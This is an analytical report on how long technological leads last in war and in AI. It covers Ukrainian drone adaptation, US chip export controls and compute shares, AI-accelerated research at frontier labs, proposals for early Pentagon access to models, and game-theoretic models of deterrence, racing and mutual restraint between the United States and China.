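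Trained crews take longer to replace than drones. A Ukrainian interviewee told Molloy that tactics matter more than the aircraft on long-range missions, because planners have to study terrain and altitude along every possible route. Ukraine has created a separate military branch and new specialist jobs for drone warfare. But crews can die or become exhausted, and Ukraine's points system gives higher rewards for killing enemy drone pilots, so crews' experience is a less secure advantage than in peacetime.

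Close links between units and manufacturers help an army use all of these. Ukrainian pilots and engineers exchange problems and fixes in group chats, and Brave1, a government programme, connects units with companies. TAF Industries, which makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month, says Ukrainian firms improve their designs every week.

Russia had a chance to fix its control links before Ukraine did. In 2023 a Russian developer, Aleksandr Barashkov, produced an encrypted radio system called Kuznechik, which later performed well in the Kursk campaign. Barashkov says the military's procurement authorities derided it at first. Russian forces kept buying drones with poorly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainian operators learned to take over the signals and disarm the drones. Ukraine has bureaucratic problems too. One mobile drone repair workshop took nine months to get certified, even though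 its inventors had written the certification criteria.

### How far the Ukrainian case carries over

How quickly each side adapts in Ukraine depends partly on how often it can examine the other's equipment. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If one in a hundred landed intact within Russian reach, Russian engineers would have 2,000 samples a month. China, by contrast, had one crashed F-117 to study. Defense.info claims that engineers can replicate captured hardware within weeks, although both sides encrypt their software to slow this down.

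Cheap commercial parts also make copying easier. When Russia copies an FPV drone, it can buy similar motors and radios from the same Chinese suppliers, which nobody could do with a stealth fighter. The Ukrainian record is therefore a good guide to how long advantages last in cheap drones, jammers and small vision models, but a poor guide for submarines or classified command systems. It also has little to do with who owns the best frontier model. Grossman and Goldman argue that a good enough model in a working weapon matters more than the most advanced one, and pixel lock is a good example.

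A lead should last longer in peacetime, because a rival has fewer signals to record and nothing to capture. But the leader also learns less about its own weapons. Excalibur had a reputation for hitting its target with one shot until Ukraine used it under Russian jamming. Ukrainian units told Schwennesen and colleagues that the American Switchblade drone was "not up to the job". Tests can also make a rival's weapons look better than they are in combat. A former US Air Force officer told the 2023 conference that captured Russian jammers had performed superbly with American crews on American ranges, but much worse when tired and poorly trained Russian soldiers operated them.

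Countries outside the war can also learn from it. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia was surely sharing what it had learned with China, and that China was watching the war in any case. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes an exchange of military knowledge already under way between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China may therefore know how to jam some American weapons that it has never faced. American manufacturers have also been warned about the jamming, but they have to modify existing stockpiles in response.

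The United States has been slow to apply the lessons about production. Horowitz and colleagues report that the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its main programme for cheap drones, but fewer than 3,000 had shipped by mid-2026. TAF could make the whole order in about a week. A wealthy country could expand production after a war began, but it would probably face the first enemy countermeasures before its new factories were ready.

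Armed forces can protect a peacetime lead by keeping certain frequencies and guidance modes secret until a war starts. The enemy would then have to develop countermeasures from the beginning, which could give the leader several weeks of good results, perhaps enough to decide a short war. But crews get less practice with these secret features, and nobody knows how well the features will work against an enemy trying to stop them.

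## Chips and AI-accelerated research as ways to make a lead last

A Ukrainian drone can follow a target using a cheap commercial chip, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of far more powerful chips, most of them designed by American companies. Washington can do little to stop ideas and downloadable models from crossing borders, so it has tried to slow the spread of AI software by limiting access to the hardware it needs. American developers also now use their own models to speed up their research and keep much of what they learn secret, which may help them stay ahead.

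### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed just within the limits. Gregory Allen, a technology policy specialist at CSIS, told Congress that officials knew by December 2022 that these chips would undermine the policy, but the government did not block them until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China. That total presumably includes other products, but Chinese companies clearly stocked up. DeepSeek reported training V3, which it released more than a year after the government blocked the H800, on H800s.

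Nvidia also made a weaker chip for China, the H20, which the Trump administration restricted in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). But by December 2025 it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A Chinese company can rent computers in another country, send its data there and download the trained model, so it does not have to own the chips. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas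 access entirely. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, adds that Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027.

A longer interval between flagship models matters because the gap grows by about a month for every month without a new Chinese model. If each flagship is five months behind at release, a six-month interval means the gap averages eight months and reaches 11 just before the next release, while a 12-month interval means it averages 11 months and reaches 17. Smaller updates between flagships would narrow the gap. Moonshot's estimate also comes from unnamed people and describes a complete cut-off, whereas the government may grant some licences.

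Enforcement is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes Moonshot getting around both American export controls and Chinese import controls. Its suppliers did not have enough chips in one place, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across several data centres. If the account is accurate, the controls made training K3 take more time and engineering effort but did not prevent it.

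### Each country's share of compute

The United States has acquired 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and its share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US holds over 70 percent of global AI compute, widening the gap with China"), attributes these estimates to Epoch AI. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, so its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

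Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, which are better evidence of where chips are than of who uses them. The Business Times mentions a Malaysian data centre where a company reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Before the November rule, Chinese companies could therefore probably use more than 10 percent of the world's compute. The American share is similar whether measured by ownership or by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, led by Google, own over 70 percent of the world's compute.

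Chinese chips can replace only some of what China cannot import. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These estimates assume that Huawei expands production very rapidly, from 800,000 chips to four million, but it would still fall further behind because Nvidia is also expanding and its chips are improving faster.

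Some recent evidence is more encouraging for China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity can reflect a low price as much as ability, so this does not prove that Chinese chips are good enough to train a frontier model. Tom's Hardware quotes a researcher at a large Chinese technology company who considers such training difficult or impossible on Chinese chips. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850 percent in the first half of 2026, and that a state-backed company was preparing to mass-produce lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. If those machines work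 well, the forecast for 2027 may be too low.

### Why a copied model still needs chips

A country that downloads or steals a model can run only as many copies as its chips allow. One copy of Kimi K3 fills 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a country with 350,000 of these chips could run 10,000 copies. A rival with seven times as many chips could run 70,000. If both countries used their copies to search for flaws in each other's software, a search that took the rival one week would take the first country seven weeks.

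Chips also limit how fast each copy of a model works. To write a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory, and its memory bandwidth is how fast it can read them. If each token requires reading 100 gigabytes of parameters, hardware that reads 8,000 gigabytes a second can write at most 80 tokens a second in a single answer. At 4,000 gigabytes a second, the limit is 40.

Nvidia's B200 has almost double the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The bandwidth of Chinese chips has been growing by about 24 percent a year, faster than that of Western chips. At that rate it would take a little over three years to double, and Nvidia's chips will also have improved by then.

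Chip controls can therefore preserve an advantage in quantity after a rival has matched the leader's best model. The usable window does not include this advantage because it ends when the rival fields its first working system. A headquarters that wants summaries of a few hundred reports a day would hardly notice a shortage of chips, but the shortage would limit a military that wants to read every intercepted message or simulate thousands of versions of a campaign overnight.

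### How better methods weaken chip controls

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software progress by this saving. If a new method lets a developer reach the same ability with a third of the compute, for example, the efficiency gain is threefold. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate:

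compute needed after t years = compute needed today / 6^t

The compute needed falls tenfold when 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could train a model as good as the leader's current one in about 15 months.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gave best estimates of about 4.5-fold a year for practical tasks and somewhat less than threefold for the ability to predict text. At 4.5-fold, the tenfold fall takes 18 months, and at threefold it takes 25. These estimates also depend on which models an analyst includes. Grok 3, for example, used a lot of compute for its ability, so the next models to reach the same level looked unusually efficient.

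Above all, the 15 months assume that the follower learns each better method as soon as the leader has it. If it learns them six months late, it needs 21 months. But the calculation also assumes that the follower never buys more chips, which is too pessimistic. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reports Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a follower starts with a seventh of the leader's compute, expands at that rate and learns every method at once, its lag is:

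ln 7 / (ln 6 + ln 3.3) ≈ 0.65 years, or about eight months

This is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, although the match is partly luck. China has roughly a seventh of America's compute, but national totals are a poor guide to the size of a single training run, and no follower learns every method at once.

A follower with less compute may also gain less from the same method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get slightly less than half the efficiency gain. If most of the important methods behave this way,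 chip controls slow a follower by more than the difference in compute alone implies.

Researchers can invent useful methods with few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Researchers could have developed many of them with eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the amount required doubled every year, so chip controls may hold back research more in future than they did in the period Barnett studied.

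Falling costs shorten a lead in any particular capability, but they don't close the overall gap, because the leader can use the same methods to build something better.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Better methods now seem to matter more than larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If an H200 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 in 90 days. A large Chinese company could plausibly obtain that many.

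Developers need compute to test ideas, many of which fail, as well as for the final training run, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If they needed it only for the final run, chip controls would do little to preserve a lead.

A leader could also stay ahead by finding better methods faster than its rivals and keeping them secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this may be happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

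METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks put the new pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including other laboratories' models gives 1.4. Using a measure of AI-led research introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for that estimate, so it is less reliable than an outside count would be.

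If only the leader doubles its pace, the usual measure of the gap is slow to reveal it. Suppose a follower starts seven months behind and continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower has made 12 months of progress and the leader 24, both measured at the old pace:

| | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking gap | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| Forward-looking gap | 7 months | 19 months |

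From the backward-looking gap alone, the follower would seem to have slipped only slightly.

Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, so the leader benefits only if it has better AI assistants or more of them. Chinese models are close to American ones at coding, which probably limits the difference in quality. The difference in numbers may matter more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's rough claim that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

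Researchers also need chips for their experiments, however good their assistants are. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. If a follower has as much labour as the leader but a seventh of the research compute, its own research progresses at about 0.42 times the leader's pace (7^−0.45). It would need nearly five times as much labour to keep up. The follower can still copy methods, which is presumably why Chinese companies have not fallen behind as fast as this formula implies.

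Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar model to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. If experiments need compute and AI doesn't increase the supply, the researchers' own work has to speed up much more than twofold for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates about tenfold, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

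Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers became this productive would also expand its research compute. When that expansion is taken into account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute is distinct from the compute used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, chip controls and AI-assisted research reinforce each other, since a Chinese company could have equally good AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas.

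### How long methods stay secret

Anthropic clearly thinks its methods are worth hiding. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also attributed the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview to human research but withheld the details, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

That jump is a fairly good test of whether secrecy can preserve a lead. Anthropic neither published its methods nor offered Mythos Preview to the general public, yet Chinese models matched it at hacking within four to seven months. Chinese developers may have learned some of the methods or found their own, but in either case secrecy did not preserve the lead for long.

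Methods also leak when researchers change employers or publish papers, and a new product at least shows rivals what is possible. Kaplan's article makes a small disclosure too, a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Rivals can learn from the chart how much progress Anthropic has made, but not which methods it used.

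American companies also learn from Chinese ones. 祁 writes that U.S. firms have adopted Chinese methods for making models more efficient, and that some OpenAI and Google models now compete strongly on cost as well as ability.

Automating more of the research could make it easier to hide, because fewer people would need to understand each result and could take it to a competitor. But AI systems doing the research would leave a detailed record in code and experiment logs, and a thief who obtained those files might learn more than any single employee could reveal. The need for human skill, which made jet engines hard to copy, would be less of an obstacle.

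### Why the gap widened in late 2026

By early December, the American lead on public tests had grown sharply, and commentators offered several explanations. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* emphasises tighter limits on chips and distillation. 祁 adds AI-assisted research, the release cycle and the change of benchmarks. The dates help to separate these explanations.

| Possible cause | When it began | Likely effect on December scores |
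|---|---|---|
| Older chip controls | October 2022 | Some, but the gap was small in July under the same controls |
| Rule on overseas data centres | 19 November 2026 | Almost none yet |
| Stronger curbs on distillation | During 2026 | Some, through the delay of GLM-5.5 |
| AI-assisted research | Late 2025 | Probably some |
| Timing of releases | October to December 2026 | Large |

The November rule came too late to explain the gap, because in October Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model in the December ranking. The rule's main effects would appear in 2027.

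Curbs on distillation probably had an effect. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is better evidence that such safeguards work than anything Anthropic or the US agencies had published, though it comes from one unnamed source. The same person expected the new chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

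Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, Chinese developers are still finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Artificial Analysis still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top Chinese model in early December, but it may not have tested GLM-5.4 by then.

The dates do not fit neatly with AI-assisted research as an explanation for the American lead. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, but nine months later Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the American frontier. Chinese developers may have sped up as well, or a growing forward-looking gap may not have been visible yet. METR also studied only Anthropic, while OpenAI and Google contributed to the American lead in December. 祁 points out that stronger American models used to help Chinese developers by giving them better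 models to distill. If curbs on distillation now prevent this while the same models speed up American research, the lead could grow for longer than a normal release cycle. 祁 concedes that there is not yet enough evidence of this change.

Unreleased models cannot directly explain a gap between public scores, though they can help develop the next public release. Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, so the estimate showed most of the acceleration even without them.

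The change in benchmarks and release timing together explain most of the 18-point gap. The remaining causes matter more for forecasting 2027, and differences between Chinese companies may help to tell them apart. Moonshot depends on rented foreign computers, while Meituan has trained a model on Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls behind and Meituan doesn't, the rule on overseas data centres is the likely reason. If both fall behind, curbs on distillation or faster American research are more plausible causes. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, so a delay at one or two wouldn't necessarily slow the country as a whole.

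## Whether a lead that keeps expiring can deter

Chinese developers have matched most American advances in AI within a year, but by then the United States has usually had something better. A government might try to deter its rivals with a lead like this, which it must keep renewing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to turn the American lead into lasting military superiority for democracies. Elbaum assumes that rivals will copy each model and wants the armed forces to have the next one ready by then.

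### How long Amodei wants the lead to last

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei urged a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The phrase suggests a lead that never ends, since the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal rival.

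By January 2025 Amodei sounded less certain. He wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, perhaps just for a while. But because AI can help build better AI, he added, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). On this view, the lead has to last only until it begins to sustain itself. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expected the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China was still behind in mass-producing advanced chips.

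Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 with tighter limits on chips and distillation. It calls an overwhelming AI advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but also says the competition has no finish line. Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), suggesting that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

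Amodei's answers on how long the lead must last therefore range from a few critical years to forever. The figures of one to three years describe how far ahead the leader should be, not how long it must stay ahead. They are also much larger than the lead the United States has had. Twelve months would be almost twice the average gap since 2023, and 24 months would be more than three times that gap.

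In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" and democracies get no security advantage from AI. The gap in 2026 is close to that, so by the company's own account such a lead would deter very little. Anthropic has a commercial reason to argue for a longer lead, because it supplies the American military and would gain from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors.

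### Giving the Pentagon new models first

Elbaum tries to lengthen the time that American forces have with each model before rivals can copy it. The plan works like this:

1. Staff from the Pentagon's AI office work inside the leading laboratories and follow what unreleased models can do.
2. When they see a leap that matters to the armed forces, the Pentagon negotiates a period of exclusive use before the public release.
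3. The National Security Council issues a "strategic overmatch" designation, which gives the company legal cover for the delay.
4. The government pays the company an "overmatch premium" to make up for lost sales.
5. Military engineers adapt the model with recent data from the region where they expect to use it, and automated tests check that each update has not broken something that used to work.

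An American executive order already sets up a voluntary system that gives the federal government access to AI models for up to 30 days before release. The system is meant for security rather than military advantage, and Elbaum wants the access to last months.

One objection to early access is that Chinese companies can start distilling a model within days of its release, however long the Pentagon has had it. Elbaum replies that laboratories release new models every four to six months, so the next model will be launching by the time a rival has copied the last one. This is probably true, but it would be so even if the Pentagon got no early access. If new models appear every five months and the rival needs seven months to match each one, the next model comes out two months before the copy.

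Early access would help more when fielding is slow. In the earlier example of the usable window, slow fielding put the leader five months behind its rival despite a seven-month head start. Thirty days of early access would cut that deficit to about four months, and three months would cut it to two. To get ahead of its rival, the Pentagon would need more than five months of early access, or it could field models faster. The last step of Elbaum's plan, which is about speed, therefore seems more valuable than exclusive access.

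Holding back one company's model may not delay rivals for long. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released the similar GPT-5.5 in the same month. The government would therefore have to delay every leading laboratory to keep a capability off the market. Elbaum acknowledges that a company that waits may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. Paying every laboratory to wait could be very expensive.

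### The case for a renewed lead

A military lead can still deter if each capability is replaced as rivals catch up to it. A government deciding when to attack considers how the two sides will compare on each possible date. Suppose China thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning a war over Taiwan this year, partly because American systems are one generation better. If the Americans always field another generation as China catches up, its chance will still be 30 percent in later years. Waiting would not improve China's odds, so if 30 percent is too low to attack now, it will also be too low later.

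A series of short leads could be more stable than a single long one. The American lead in stealth fighters lasted 11 or 12 years, and towards the end prototypes of China's J-20 were flying in public view. A rival in that position can tell roughly when the lead will end and wait until then. If the leader's advantage instead comes from models that do not exist yet, the rival cannot tell when it will end or prepare countermeasures to those models.

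A lead can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and public benchmarks make this easier than it was with most older weapons. According to Anthropic, after it announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. The announcement impressed the analyst even though the company had not published the exploits.

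Specific military advantages are much harder to demonstrate. If the United States proved that it could shut down a Chinese air-defence network, Chinese engineers would look for the flaw and fix it. Revealing a drone's secret guidance mode would similarly help an adversary counter it. The capabilities most useful in the first weeks of a war may therefore do little to deter one.

### The case against relying on it

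Governments plan armed forces over decades. The F-22 entered service about twenty years after its programme began, while a frontier model is usually out of date within months. A country that trusts its AI enough to buy fewer ships or aircraft saves money for as long as the AI lead lasts. If the lead disappears, the country cannot replace the missing ships in seven months. Imperial Germany built its first dreadnought quickly, and that still took 26 months.

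A single missed generation can also end the lead. If the leader releases a new model every five months and its rival is seven months behind, the leader normally has something the rival lacks. But if the model due five months after the last release fails or arrives five months late, the leader has nothing new until month ten. The rival catches up in month seven, so the two sides are level for three months.

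Over ten years the leader would have to produce 24 generations on this schedule. If each has a 98 percent chance of arriving on time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all of them do is:

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

At 90 percent reliability, the chance is only 8 percent. The leader should therefore expect to lose its lead from time to time.

Three months of parity would not necessarily be dangerous. An enemy can rarely predict when a model will be late, and it might need longer than three months to prepare an invasion. The leader's ships and trained crews would also be as good as before. A missed generation matters much more if the leader has cut its other forces, or if both sides take the delay as a sign that the leader will stay level or fall behind.

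### When a leader would rather fight than wait

A country that expects to lose its military advantage may be tempted to use it while it lasts. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this temptation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two countries can usually find a bargain that suits both better than a war, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. But a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain, since it will later be able to demand a better one.

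A simplified version of the argument has two countries dividing something worth 1 in each period. It uses four quantities:

- p is the leader's chance of winning a war now.
- q is its chance of winning after the balance has shifted.
- c is what the leader loses in every period as a result of having fought.
- d is the value it places on the next period compared with the present one.

Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. An income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d) in total, so:

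value of war now = (p − c) / (1 − d)

If the leader keeps the peace, the most it can get from the rival in the current period is everything, which is worth 1. After the shift, the rival concedes only as much as the leader could expect to gain by fighting at that point:

best value of peace = 1 + d(q − c) / (1 − d)

The leader prefers war if the first value is greater than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives:

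p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + c)

The formula applies when q is greater than c. Otherwise a later war would be worth less than nothing to the leader, and the rival would stop conceding anything.

Suppose p is 0.7, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1. If the leader's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.5, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.11, so the leader prefers war. If it can renew its lead and keep its chance at 0.7, the left side is 0.07, so it prefers peace. The table also shows two smaller falls.

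| Leader's chance of winning next period | Value of war now | Best value of peace | Leader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (lead renewed) | 6 | 6.4 | Peace |
| 68% | 6 | 6.2 | Peace |
| 65% | 6 | 5.95 | War |
| 50% | 6 | 4.6 | War |

To prevent a war in the last case, the rival would have to give the leader 2.4 in the current period, more than twice everything there is to divide. It could promise to give the rest later, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep that promise.

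The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the leader's chance of winning a war fell from 70 to 50 percent in ten steps of two points, the rival could compensate the leader at every step, and the leader would never prefer war. An advantage that erodes gradually is therefore safer than one that a single countermeasure might destroy.

The leader must also believe that it will renew its lead. If renewal keeps its chance of winning at 70 percent and failure to renew cuts it to 50, it prefers war unless it is at least 78 percent sure that it will renew. A government that privately doubts its next model could therefore be more dangerous than a confident one with the same lead today.

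The leader is no longer tempted to fight if war is costly enough. When c is above 0.6, fighting now is worth less than 1, so the leader would do better to accept what the rival can offer in the current period. A war likely to turn nuclear could easily be that costly.

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that both governments know the odds and costs of war exactly, whereas real governments often overestimate their chances. It also assumes that war ends in total victory or defeat, that renewing the lead is free, and that allies, law and domestic opposition do not restrain the leading state. Above all, nobody knows how much a seven-month lead in AI changes the chance of winning a war. A fall of 20 points from losing one generation of AI models seems far too large. Excalibur shells lost most of their accuracy in Ukraine within months, and that did not decide the war.

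### A growing lead can provoke the follower

The same reasoning applies to a weaker country that expects to become weaker still. If China's chance of winning were 30 percent now and 15 percent later, with the same values for d and c, war now would be worth 2 and peace at most 1.45. China would prefer to fight now, despite expecting to lose, because its chance of winning would fall if it waited.

A steady gap is therefore safer in this model than one that shrinks or grows quickly. This is a problem for Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, in which the American lead grows in a self-reinforcing cycle. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage Amodei wants. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* quotes the complaint that Amodei overlooks the security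 dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another.

Anthropic might answer that China would be too far behind to attack with any hope of success. That may be right once the lead is very large, but before then China could see the lead growing and still act against it.

### Whether a brief lead could be decisive

Some people expect a lead of months to be enough, because they think it could produce superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Amodei imagines a data centre running AIs equivalent to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working at ten times human speed. A seven-month lead would give these AIs almost six years' worth of thinking. They could use some of it to design weapons and some to improve themselves, which might extend the lead. But factories and flight tests would not run ten times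 faster, and Amodei accepts that the physical world could slow such a system down.

Amodei also argues that countermeasures would require AI as powerful as the attacker's. Soldiers in Ukraine stop drones with nets and shotguns, which gives some reason to doubt this. Nets would be much less useful against millions of coordinated drones, so his argument may hold for the extreme case he has in mind but not for weaker systems.

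Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The new AI must improve military power too abruptly for rivals to keep up or intervene in time, and it must prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. If progress is gradual, other states can see where it is heading and build their own systems. The record so far fits gradual progress better. Even Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability gave the United States a lead of only months. That record will be a poorer guide if AI-accelerated research makes the jumps bigger.

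Katzke and Futerman accept both conditions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it is not racing and the leader has no need to race either.
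- The leader hides its progress, which would be very difficult because large projects use conspicuous amounts of electricity and equipment.
- The rival thinks it may win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Rivals that can steal the leader's research will keep pace, and those that can't have more reason to attack. A country that won the race might also lose control of the system it had built, or a few people might use it to take power at home.

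### Mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which contradicts their description of the game.) If s is the chance that the other side holds back, a country does better to hold back when:

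10s > 2s + 1(1 − s)

This is true whenever s is above one ninth, so even a very suspicious government would choose restraint. But the result depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would show restraint.

Their other example shows why trust is hard to establish. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. The United States will then race to build one. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would change that decision.

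Amodei has since moved part of the way towards restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause, wants to keep export controls and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

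These aims conflict unless China slows down too. If the United States delayed its models by a year while China continued at its old pace, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month Chinese one. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than inspecting each other's data centres.

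In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about the US losing some of its lead. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. If so, the US could give up some of its lead in quality and remain ahead in quantity, provided that its export controls hold.

### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

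Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, that does not require either side to be ahead. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state knows this and so has a reason not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

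On this view, a modest lead that keeps expiring may be safer than a long one. A rival that expects to catch up in seven months has little reason to bomb a data centre, but one that expects never to catch up might consider it. The threat of sabotage would then limit the size of a lead without preventing one.

China would find it hard to know when to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but American laboratories release better models every few months, and none of them is obviously the one that a rival cannot tolerate. China may be too late if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion could start a war over a model that poses no military threat.

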